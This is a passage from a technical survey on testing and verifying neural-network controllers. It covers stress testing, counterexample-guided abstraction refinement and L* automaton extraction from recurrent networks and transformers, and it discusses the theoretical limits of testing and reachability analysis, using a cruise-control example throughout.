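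The likelihood term in adaptive stress testing keeps scenarios realistic only to the extent that the model of the environment is accurate. Several of the near collisions found by Lee and colleagues required a pilot to fly opposite to an instruction for five seconds before obeying it, which pilots do not normally do. Engineers still have to read the results and discard such cases.

A second policy can show whether a failure was avoidable. Lin and colleagues published additional agents to confirm that the failures in their tasks were solvable, much as Kang and colleagues did for fuzzers. Lee and colleagues built the check into the search by running ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, and rewarding near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X.

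This check discards any failure that both systems share. Several Go programs have the ring weakness, so a second program might have lost too and made the loss look unavoidable. Amateurs were a better check because they beat the adversary, which showed that the loss was avoidable.

Searching with a second policy also doesn't show how often a situation will occur, and that frequency can change once people know about a failure. Before 2022, a realistic model of Go opponents would have given the ring strategy almost no probability. Since Wang and colleagues published it, others have used it to beat several top programs.

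## Refining an abstraction with counterexamples

A counterexample is an input on which the abstraction and the system disagree. A search or a fuzzer finds one when it produces a run that the abstraction rejects. Engineers then refine the abstraction, which here means changing it to accept the new run and, ideally, similar runs that nobody has recorded.

The best-known form of refinement works in the opposite direction. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, verify ordinary programs. Their first model $M_0$ comes from an automatic analysis of the program's control structure, so it contains everything the program can do, and usually more. A model checker then looks for a path to an error. If the program can follow that path, the error is real. If it can't, the path is spurious, and they refine the model to exclude it. Each refinement shrinks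 the model's language without losing any real behaviour:

$$L(M_0) \supseteq L(M_1) \supseteq L(M_2) \supseteq \dots \supseteq \mathrm{Traces}_X(S)$$

An abstraction built from recordings lacks some real behaviour and allows some spurious behaviour, so engineers have to both add and remove behaviour.

### Both operations on the cruise diagram

Suppose a test driver records a long traffic jam in which the controller goes from follow to brake to hold and, after a press of the accelerator, back to follow. The diagram rejects this run. To add the missing behaviour, the engineers draw a state for hold, an arrow into it from brake, a loop, and an arrow from hold back to follow.

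Next, the engineers use a model checker to test whether the car can drive off by itself after standing for a minute. It finds a path with sixty seconds in *brake* followed by *follow*. The engineers recreate this on a test track, and the car stays put. The path is spurious because the loop on *brake* lets the diagram stay in that state for any length of time. To remove the path, they have to split *brake* into about thirty states, one for each second of standstill before *hold*. The split also fixes an error they had introduced, because their new arrow allowed the controller to enter *hold* after a single second in *brake*.

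The test drive is weaker evidence than Clarke and colleagues have, because it is a single run, whereas they can symbolically analyse all the program's runs along a path. Another drive with a slightly different speed or distance might follow the path that this one did not. If engineers delete an arrow because one drive did not take it, they may create a new coverage gap. This problem does not arise if the system is deterministic and its inputs come from a finite alphabet, because each input sequence then has exactly one run. Most work on extracting automata from networks makes both assumptions.

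### How L* learns an automaton

Dana Angluin's algorithm L*, published in 1987, learns an automaton using two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the system accepts a particular sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the system on every sequence, and returns either yes or a counterexample.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, point out that finding the smallest automaton for a fixed set of examples is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast. L* needs only polynomial time, but it requires someone to answer its membership and equivalence queries.

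Suppose the cruise controller has two inputs, w (the car ahead waits for ten seconds) and g (the car ahead moves off). The controller "accepts" a sequence if its own car is moving at the end. L* starts with short sequences. The controller's car is moving at first, stands after w or ww, and moves after g or wg. L* therefore proposes an automaton with two states, moving and standing, in which w always leads to standing and g always leads to moving. The shortest counterexample is wwwg, because after thirty seconds of waiting the controller is in hold and its car remains standing when the car ahead moves off.

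L* adds this sequence and its beginnings to a table. Each row is a sequence so far, each column is a continuation, and membership queries supply the entries. With only the first column, w, ww and www look the same. A following g separates www from the other two, so L* adds a column for g. A following wg then separates w from ww:

| Sequence so far | Then nothing | Then g | Then wg |
|---|---|---|---|
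| (none) | Moving | Moving | Moving |
| w | Standing | Moving | Moving |
| ww | Standing | Moving | Standing |
| www | Standing | Standing | Standing |

The four different rows become four states, and the last one is hold. L* found hold from the car's behaviour alone, without using hidden states. Two rows differ only if the system behaved differently, so L* never proposes more states than the smallest automaton that matches the system exactly.

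But someone had to supply the counterexample wwwg. If each letter stood for one second instead of ten, the shortest counterexample would be thirty w's followed by a g, and a random sequence of 31 letters would match it about once in two billion tries. The alphabet also has no letter for the pedal, so the finished automaton has no transition out of hold.

### A network as the teacher

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied L* to trained recurrent networks that accept or reject sequences. Membership queries are simple, because they can just run the network. Equivalence queries are probably intractable, so they approximate them with a second hypothesis about the network, made by dividing its hidden states into regions:

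1. Treat all hidden states as one region.
2. Let L* ask membership queries until it proposes an automaton.
3. Feed the same inputs to the automaton and the network, shortest sequences first, and note which automaton state goes with which region. Explore onwards only from the first hidden state found in each region.
4. If the network and the automaton disagree about a sequence, give it to L* as a counterexample and return to step 2.
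5. If one region goes with two different automaton states, look for a continuation that the automaton accepts after only one of them. Run the network on both sequences with that continuation. If it disagrees with the automaton on either, L* gets a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the region is too coarse, so split it and restart step 3.
6. Stop when a comparison ends without a conflict or time runs out, and return the last automaton from L*.

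Each disagreement therefore leads to a correction in either the automaton or the regions. The network's output determines which, so every counterexample is real. A split normally adds only one region, and a support vector machine (a standard classifier) draws the boundary between the conflicting hidden states. The first split is much more aggressive because the method might otherwise stop at a tiny, wrong automaton. It cuts along the ten or so dimensions in which the conflicting states differ most, which can create up to 1,024 regions.

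The cruise controller shows how that could happen. Suppose L* has proposed the two-state automaton, and the hidden states after w, ww and www all lie in one region. The comparison explores that region only from the hidden state after w. It confirms that the car also stands after ww, but because ww leads to the same region and automaton state as w, it explores no further and never tries wwwg. The automaton and the regions agree because both have merged hold with ordinary standing. The aggressive first split would prevent this only if one of its dimensions tracked the length of the stop.

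Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two hypotheses does not guarantee that the automaton matches the network. In one of 54 extractions from networks trained on small random languages, the method accepted a two-state automaton for a network whose target language needed five states. In 36 of the 54, it stopped at exactly the target automaton.

### Parentheses and e-mail addresses

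A harder test used strings of letters and parentheses in which every opening parenthesis needs a matching closing one. No finite automaton can recognise this language at every nesting depth, but larger automata can handle deeper nesting. Weiss and colleagues trained two common types of recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM, on about 44,700 strings each, nested up to 11 deep. They then ran L* for 400 seconds, with either their own equivalence queries or random strings:

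| Network | Equivalence queries | Depth reached | Agreement with the network on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Regions | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | Random strings | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | Regions | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | Random strings | 3 | 94.19% |

L* learned one more level of nesting from almost every counterexample. Random strings seldom contain deep, balanced nesting. A random six-character string drawn from 28 possible characters is `((()))` about once in 482 million tries, but the region-based search found that string in about two seconds. Near the end of the GRU's extraction, the search also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network had made no mistakes on its training strings.

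An LSTM trained to recognise simple e-mail addresses had a perfect score on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the LSTM accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @ sign. Testing random strings for 400 seconds revealed no such error. The test set probably missed these errors because its invalid addresses were made in the same way as those in the training set, by altering a few characters of valid addresses.

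L* built a 134-state automaton for the e-mail network, but it did little better than chance on the training strings, which made it useless as an abstraction. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton can describe what the network learned.

Clustering the hidden states recorded on the training data, with up to 100 clusters, produced automata for the parentheses that were nearly correct to depth 3 but accepted some unbalanced strings. For the e-mail addresses, it produced an automaton that rejected every string. The clusters are fixed before extraction begins, so extraction cannot split a cluster that merges two regimes.

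In another experiment, a network learned to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order among letters. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct automaton for that language. The search ran for another 85 seconds before it found that the network also accepted aca11. An engineer who stopped at the first automaton would have had an accurate description of the intended language, but a model of the network with a coverage gap.

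### Tests that start from the current automaton

In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Pill and colleagues (2022) answer equivalence queries with conformance testing, which runs the same sequences on the automaton and the network and compares the outputs, without using hidden states. Each test goes to a known state of the current automaton, continues with random inputs, and ends with a sequence that distinguishes states. A complete set of such tests would prove equivalence if the network had no more than a chosen number of states, but the number of tests grows exponentially, so they run a random selection.

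Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, a doctoral thesis, gives detailed results for networks trained on the Tomita grammars, seven small languages of zeros and ones. Every network had perfect training and test scores. The table shows how many states L* found within 500 seconds:

| Tomita grammar | Regions (Weiss and colleagues) | Random strings | Guided tests |
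|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

Because L* never proposes more states than an exact model needs, the smaller automata in a row must be wrong somewhere. A two-state automaton can recognise the first grammar, which accepts strings made up only of ones, but matching the network trained on it takes at least 46 states. The state counts don't show how often the differences matter, though. The networks were very accurate on strings no longer than those in training, so the extra states probably describe mistakes on longer strings.

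In a separate run on the third grammar, guided testing took 1,428 tries to find the first string on which the network differed from the correct five-state automaton, while random testing took 33,929. After that, guided testing found each further counterexample within 124 tries, because L* had added states from which the next tests could start. By the time the random search stopped at 46 states, the guided search had passed 400.

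On balanced parentheses, the method of Weiss and colleagues found only two counterexamples before it accepted an automaton. The network was not the one on which they had reached depth 8. Guided tests proved the automaton wrong within five seconds, with strings such as `((ik()fa))`. A variant that concentrates on inputs that change the automaton's state took at most a few hundredths of a second to do the same. This variant suits the language because only parentheses change the nesting depth, while letters leave the state unchanged.

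This guidance might do little to help tests reach hold. With one-second letters, the automaton has a single standing state until some test reaches hold. A guided test can start from that state, but it still needs another 29 w's and a g, which random inputs produce about once in a billion tries. The variant has a setting for how often the input should leave the state unchanged. At 90%, about one stop in 21 would last long enough, but engineers would be unlikely to choose that value unless they already suspected that long stops mattered.

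The random tests in these comparisons guaranteed, with 99% confidence, that at most one string in 1,000 from the same random source would reveal an error in the final automaton. On the parentheses, guided tests then found errors after 166 tries on average. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only strings from its own source, as a bound on unseen mass does. Guided tests give no such guarantee, because their distribution changes with every new automaton.

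The method won a 2023 competition for extracting simple models from networks trained on undisclosed tasks. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, describe an 18-state automaton with an error rate of 0.0002% on the organisers' hidden data, though stronger tests still found many counterexamples to it. For another network, going from 200 states to 7,708 reduced the error rate only from 0.12% to 0.075%. An engineer who wants a readable diagram might reasonably stop early and accept the gap. For a third network, they found no meaningful structure.

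### Counterexamples from fuzzers and from requirements

A fuzzer can supply counterexamples too. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (Smetsers, Moerman and colleagues, 2016) compared the fuzzer AFL with automaton learning combined with conformance tests, using programs from a verification contest. In nine programs with hidden error states, the two approaches together found 273 such states. AFL found 271 and the learner 252, so each found some that the other missed.

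The learner then received AFL's saved inputs as possible counterexamples. On one program from the previous year's contest, it had found 21 states and one of 23 known errors after four hours with conformance tests alone. After a day of fuzzing, it used AFL's inputs to find 7,402 states and 21 of the errors in 16 minutes. A neural network runs nearly the same code on every input, so engineers would have to replace AFL's code-based measure of novelty with another, such as coverage of a grid of hidden states.

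When engineers want to check only one requirement, they can use it to direct the refinement, as Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022) do in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*. Whenever L* proposes an automaton, a model checker looks for a sequence that the automaton accepts and the requirement forbids. If the network also accepts the sequence, the error is real and the procedure stops. If not, the sequence is spurious and L* uses it to correct the automaton. Once the automaton meets the requirement, they search random sequences for any that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. The procedure removes spurious behaviour and adds missing behaviour, much as the engineers did by hand with the cruise diagram.

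They tested it on 138 combinations of a network and a requirement:

| Method | Average time | Combinations with an error found | Average length of the error | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing only | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract an automaton, then check it | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

Random testing found errors in 13 more cases, but its sequences were ten times as long, which made them harder to interpret. In 81 of the 109 cases, the property-directed method also found a loop in the automaton that produced further errors when repeated, which suggests a systematic fault in the network.

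The final automata had 26 states on average, compared with 319 when extraction came first. They are small partly because refinement can stop as soon as it finds an error. If engineers check only that the cruise controller never gets too close to the car ahead, refinement may end before the automaton has to distinguish hold from brake.

### Transformers and newer methods

A transformer can look back at the whole sequence at each step, and does not pass a hidden state from one step to the next as a recurrent network does. Adriaensen and Maene therefore take the numbers a transformer computes just before its output and divide them into regions, as Weiss and colleagues did with hidden states. They also extend L* to Moore machines, so a state can have any of several outputs instead of just accept or reject.

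One experiment used small one-layer transformers trained on sequences of 32 symbols. For six simple languages, the extraction method recovered the intended machine in 17 of 18 cases. It failed on Parity, which requires deciding whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. The transformers had not learned this task for long sequences, and the extracted machines matched their outputs only about half the time near the end of 100-symbol tests.

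Even when the method recovers the intended machine, that machine can miss some of a transformer's behaviour. In one of the six languages, the symbols move a marker left or right along three squares. The method returned the intended machine for all three transformers, but on sequences of 100 symbols the transformers departed from it after about 77 symbols on average. The search for counterexamples compares short sequences first, and it stopped before reaching any of these mistakes.

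Adriaensen and Maene also used extraction to examine how training affects what a transformer learns. Transformers trained only on valid sequences did not learn the state that a sequence enters once no continuation can make it valid, which no training example had entered. A common accuracy score can miss such errors, so a transformer that has learned the wrong language can still score perfectly.

*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first simulates the transformer as a machine with continuous states, then applies L* to that machine. Adriaensen and Maene object that the first step trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, so the regions describe the recurrent network's internal states rather than the transformer's. They consider the extra network unnecessary.

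For recurrent networks, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, replace the support vector machines with flat boundaries, which take less computation. They also try starting from clusters of hidden states to reduce the number of splits. Their equivalence queries compare sequences only up to the length of the longest training sequence, so they would miss a regime that takes longer to appear.

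These methods reduce the computation needed for extraction and extend it to more kinds of network, but they still approximate the equivalence query. They are also practical only with a small alphabet, because L* fills in a row for every combination of state and input. An automaton with 50 states and a language model's vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would require five million rows. Engineers would first have to group the tokens into a few types, and the automaton would omit any behaviour that depends on differences between tokens of the same type.

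## What refinement cannot establish

Refinement stops when engineers find no more counterexamples. Either none exist or the search missed them, and engineers who can only run the system and observe it cannot be sure which. Several arguments lead to this conclusion from different assumptions, so an answer to one may not help with the others.

### A difference can always come later

In 1956 Edward Moore showed that no finite experiment can distinguish a finite-state machine from every other finite-state machine. Vaandrager and Melse (2025) explain why in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test has $N$ inputs, a second machine could behave exactly like the first for $N$ inputs and differently afterwards, and it would pass every test. It needs only finitely many extra states to count to $N$, so it is still a finite-state machine.

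Moore used a combination lock as an example of a difference that is hard to find. If a keypad has $k$ keys and the code has $n$ digits, only one of the $k^n$ possible sequences opens the lock. With ten keys and six digits, that is one in a million. An engineer who has tried 999,999 codes without success still can't tell the lock from a keypad that is wired to nothing. Yet the lock has only seven states, which track how many correct digits someone has entered so far. Even a system with few states can therefore have behaviour that testing is unlikely to find.

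The cruise controller enters its hold regime only after thirty one-second waits in a row. This sequence is easy to guess, but only for someone who thinks of trying long repetitions.

Moore's argument relies on machines of unlimited size, whereas a real controller has a fixed amount of memory, which limits its number of states. That limit is far too large to use, since the speech recogniser from the first section could have up to $2^{131{,}072}$ hidden states. The statistical bounds on unseen mass avoid this problem because they cover only what is likely to happen under the test conditions.

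### Test suites that assume a maximum size

Engineers can prove by testing that the automaton matches the system if they assume that the system has at most $m$ states. A test suite is $m$-complete if every machine with at most $m$ states either fails one of the tests or matches the automaton. The usual suites work like the guided tests in the previous section, but they replace the random middle part with every input sequence of a certain length, because the extra states might form a combination lock.

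For an automaton with $n$ states and $k$ inputs, Smetsers and colleagues give the total length of all the tests, in the worst case, as of order

$$k^{\,m-n+1}\, n^3$$

With ten states and five inputs, this comes to:

| Assumed maximum number of states | Extra states | Order of total test length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 15 | 5 | 15.6 million |
| 20 | 10 | 49 billion |
| 40 | 30 | $5 \times 10^{24}$ |

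The last two rows are more plausible than they look. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional yes-or-no variable in a system can double its number of states, so two forgotten variables could turn ten states into forty. In their own experiments, Smetsers and colleagues drew tests at random from the suite, with a middle part of eleven inputs on average. They gave up the guarantee by not running the full suite.

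Given a finished test suite, one can also calculate a size at which some faulty machine will pass it. Bonifacio and Moura (2015), in *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites*, look for the shortest test that cannot be turned into another test in the suite by inserting more inputs. If this test has $s$ inputs, they make $s+1$ copies of the $n$-state automaton. The faulty machine starts in the first copy and moves to the next one whenever the next input of that test arrives in the right state. Only one of its outputs, in the last copy, is wrong. To trigger that output, a test would have to contain all $s$ inputs in order and at least one more, and the suite has no such test. There is therefore always a faulty machine with $(s+1)n$ states that passes the suite.

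In the example, the automaton has two states and the suite consists of the input sequences 0000 and 100. These tests expose every faulty machine with at most two states. The construction gives a faulty machine with eight states, only four of which it can enter. It passes both tests but gives a wrong output on 1000. For a ten-state automaton and a suite whose shortest test has 30 inputs, 310 states would be enough for a faulty machine to pass every test.

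### Assuming that unknown states are close to known ones

Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on the number of states with a limit on distance. Let $A$ be a set of input sequences that together reach every state of the automaton. They assume that every state of the real system can be reached by a sequence in $A$ followed by at most $k$ further inputs. (Here $k$ is a distance and no longer the number of inputs.) A test suite is $k$-$A$-complete if it exposes every faulty machine that meets this assumption and every machine in which two sequences in $A$ lead to equivalent states.

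This allows for far more extra states. One of their examples is a 55-state model of the software that handles internet connections in an operating system, with 13 possible inputs. The model has 715 transitions, and the sequences in $A$ use 54 of them to reach the other known states. The remaining 661 could each lead to a new state, and each of those could lead to 13 more. With $k = 2$, the real system can therefore have up to

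$$55 + 661 + 661 \times 13 = 9{,}309$$

states. The older guarantee, with two extra states, stops at 57. Engineers may not even need new tests, because Vaandrager and Melse prove that two widely used methods for building $m$-complete suites already meet the new condition. They also give counterexamples for three other methods, which leave out tests that are unnecessary only under the old assumption.

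The number of tests still grows exponentially with the distance. For the 55-state model and $k = 2$, the suite must include $55 \times 13^3 = 120{,}835$ combinations of a known state and three further inputs, before adding the endings that identify states. The new assumption also helps little with a combination lock, whose states form a long chain. Suppose the current automaton of the cruise controller has two states, moving and standing. With ten-second inputs, hold is two steps beyond the first standing state, so a suite with $k = 2$ would find it. With one-second inputs, hold is 29 steps away, and the suite would need more than two billion sequences.

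Engineers can work out from a neural network's design how many values the hidden state has and how many bits each value takes up, but not how many of the possible hidden states differ in behaviour or how many steps separate the unfamiliar ones from the familiar ones. They cannot infer these last two numbers from the task either, since an exact model of one of Muškardin's networks needed at least 46 states for a two-state task.

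Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often real faulty systems meet their assumption for small $k$. They cite experiments by Hübner and others on a train speed monitor and an airbag controller, in which $m$-complete suites found more faults than random tests, even among faults that violated the assumption about size. Such a suite can therefore be worth running even when nobody believes the assumption, but a clean result is then ordinary evidence, not proof.

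### Recordings show only what the system does

Moore's engineers could choose the inputs. Engineers who only have recordings face a further limit, which E. Mark Gold proved in 1967. Gold studied learners that receive example sequences from a language one at a time and guess the language after each. Every sequence in the language eventually appears, and no others do. A learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. Gold showed that no single learner can succeed on all regular languages, the languages that finite automata can recognise.

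To see why, let $L_n$ be the language in which the cruise controller can brake to a stop and stand for at most $n$ seconds before it follows the traffic again, and let $L_\infty$ be the same language with no limit on the stop. Each of these has a finite automaton, and each $L_n$ contains every $L_m$ with $m < n$. A learner that takes the longest stop seen so far as the limit will eventually be right about any $L_n$, but if the true language is $L_\infty$, it will keep changing its guess forever. Another learner might conclude after a few hundred stops that any length is possible. If the true language is $L_{30}$, that conclusion is wrong, but no recording will ever contradict it.

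Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, shows that every other learner fails too. The learner sees examples from $L_1$ until it guesses $L_1$, then from $L_2$ until it guesses $L_2$, and so on. If it keeps changing its guess to match, it never settles on one language, although all the examples belong to $L_\infty$. If it stops changing its guess at some point, it has settled on a wrong one.

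The usual way of building an abstraction works like the bolder learner. The cruise diagram has a loop on brake, which generalises from a few short stops to stops of any length. Recordings can reveal a coverage gap but not spurious behaviour, since a 60-second stop may be missing only because nobody has recorded one yet. A learner that never generalises avoids spurious behaviour, but it has a gap for every stop longer than those recorded.

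People often misread this theorem, as Johnson explains. It depends on the range of languages that might be true, not on how much the learner can remember or which rules of thumb it follows. Any single language can be learned on its own, because a learner that always guesses that language would be right. If engineers knew that no behaviour of the controller depended on stops longer than a minute, the list of possibilities would be finite and the cautious learner would succeed. However, they cannot establish this from the recordings.

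The more common solution is to get negative examples. According to Gold's abstract, as reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, even the much larger class of context-sensitive languages is learnable from an informant, a source that tells the learner whether each sequence belongs to the language. Engineers who can run a network can use it as an informant, as L* does with its membership queries. If the system is deterministic, an ordinary recording also contains some negative information, because the recorded response to an input sequence rules out every other response to that sequence.

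But Gold's definition of success does not require the learner to know when it has succeeded. An engineer with an informant may have the correct automaton and be unable to tell, which leads back to Moore's problem.

### Behaviour that has no exact automaton

Some behaviour does not fit into any finite number of states. Suppose a cruise controller makes up for lost time. After a stop of $n$ seconds, it drives slightly above the set speed for $n$ seconds and then returns to normal. Stops of different lengths must leave it in different states, because it will return to normal at different times, so an exact automaton would need infinitely many states. Each longer stop that engineers test produces another counterexample and adds another state. The networks trained on nested parentheses in the previous section showed the same pattern, with about one counterexample for each level of nesting.

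A computer can only count up to some limit, so an exact automaton does exist for the real controller. But if the controller counts seconds in a 32-bit number, the automaton has more than four billion states, too many to be useful as a summary.

Engineers may not need an exact automaton. They can draw a single "catching up" state with a loop that lets the car catch up for any length of time. This closes the coverage gap for stops of every length but allows some spurious behaviour, because the diagram no longer shows that the two durations match. L* would not produce such a diagram, since it builds deterministic machines and keeps splitting states to make them exact. Another option is a richer model, such as an automaton with a clock. Vaandrager and Melse leave extending their complete test suites to such models for future work.

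### A variable that nobody recorded

Refinement splits an abstract state only when the tests include two runs that looked the same but turned out differently. Suppose the cruise controller also reads the outside temperature and keeps a longer distance below freezing. If engineers run every test in summer, no two runs will conflict because of temperature, so refinement will not split any state by temperature. Even a perfect answer to L*'s equivalence query would not help, because the query covers only sequences of the chosen inputs. If temperature is not among those inputs, the automaton can match the system on all of the sequences and still give the wrong distance below freezing.

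If the temperature does vary during the tests, the controller will seem to behave at random, as it did when the pedals were missing from the log. The engineers will then know that the log is missing something, but not what it is.

Engineers can log more variables, but each one makes complete testing take longer. Adding one yes-or-no variable to every input doubles the number of possible inputs. For the ten-state automaton with five extra states, going from five inputs to ten raises the total test length from on the order of 15.6 million to on the order of a billion. Engineers eventually have to leave out the variables they think probably do not matter, and testing cannot check whether they were right.

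### Reading the weights

Most of these arguments depend on treating the system as a black box. Engineers often have a network's weights, and a verifier can use them to prove a statement about all the hidden states in a cell at once, including those that no run has reached. If it proves all the completeness conditions of Jeppu and colleagues, the abstraction has no coverage gap, and the engineers do not have to guess the number of states. The verifier also needs a range for every input of the network, so the engineers cannot leave out an input such as temperature by accident.

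To follow the system over time, the verifier needs a model of the environment as well. Reachability analysis combines the controller with this model:

1. Start with a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds.
2. Compute limits on the controller's output that hold for every state in the set.
3. Use the environment model to compute a new set that contains every state the system could reach by the controller's next decision.
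4. Check whether the new set overlaps any unsafe states, and return to step 2.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) follows this pattern. It uses a method called CROWN to bound the network's output between two linear functions of the input. It then holds the control signal constant until the next decision and follows the motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an added margin of error.

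The sets are nearly always larger than they need to be, and the excess can grow at every step. As an invented example, suppose $x$ is the car's deviation from the desired distance in metres, and starts between −1 and 1. At each step the controller outputs $u = -x$, and the deviation changes to

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + 0.5\,u$$

The true deviation halves each time. But a verifier that remembers only that $u$ lies between −1 and 1 has to allow for $x = 1$ together with $u = 1$, which never happens, and so it gets a range of ±1.5. A verifier that knows $u$ to be within 0.1 of $-x$ does much better:

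| What the verifier keeps | Range after one step | Range after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact relation between $x$ and $u$ | ±0.5 | ±0.03 |
| Linear limits, within 0.1 of $-x$ | ±0.55 | ±0.13 |
| Separate ranges for $x$ and $u$ | ±1.5 | ±7.6 |

With separate ranges, the verifier could not prove that the car stays within two metres of the desired distance, even though the car never deviates from it by more than one.

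Splitting the starting set also helps. If the verifier in the last row treats the four quarters of the range from −1 to 1 separately, its result after one step shrinks from ±1.5 to ±0.75. But four pieces per variable make 256 pieces for a system with four variables. Akinwande and colleagues try to split only where it is worthwhile. Their program, CLIPPER, can divide a range of states in two or separate the cases where a particular neuron is on from those where it is off. It computes limits for many of these pieces in parallel on graphics processors and tracks how the states at different times depend on each other. They report significant improvements over earlier tools, some of which lost too much precision while others could not handle large networks.

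### What the tools can handle

The annual verification competition is fairly representative of the field. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe five tools and 12 problems. The problems include the neural cruise controller described earlier, a cart that must stay within set limits for 20 seconds, and a simple vehicle that must reach a target within ten seconds. The vehicle's starting position varies by only 0.05 in each direction, and its controller has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues reported on four tools and again 12 problems.

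The controllers in the competition are small networks by current standards. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that verifying a neural network is NP-complete even without an environment, and that verifiers still cannot handle very large networks. The controllers are also feedforward networks, which have no memory. A recurrent controller's hidden state would become part of the set that the verifier has to track, so even a hidden state of 64 numbers would add 64 variables.

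Loose limits do not make a proof wrong, but they lead to false alarms. A verifier might report that the controller could go from brake to a cell that no recording has reached. That cell could be hold or an artefact of the approximation. The tool CORA addresses part of this problem by simulating random runs first. If a run breaks the requirement, CORA confirms the violation with reachability analysis. Otherwise, it attempts a proof.

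The environment model is harder to check, because it is not in the weights. In the competition's cruise-control problem, the two cars start between 79 and 100 metres apart. The car ahead always brakes with the same command, and its initial speed varies by just 0.2 metres per second. No third car cuts in, and the road has no hills. A proof for these conditions does not cover a car ahead that brakes harder.

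Even a small modelling choice can change the result. Most of the tools model a controller that makes a decision at fixed intervals and keeps its output constant in between, but immrax could only model one that reacts continuously. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute differing results on two of the 12 problems to this.

Engineers can cover more behaviour by widening the ranges in the model, for example by letting the car ahead brake with any force from gentle to maximum. But the computed sets then grow faster and the proof is more likely to fail. The engineers also have to know which ranges to widen. If they model the traffic from motorway recordings and assume that no stop lasts longer than five seconds, a verifier could correctly prove that the modelled car never enters hold, even though the real car would enter it in a long traffic jam.
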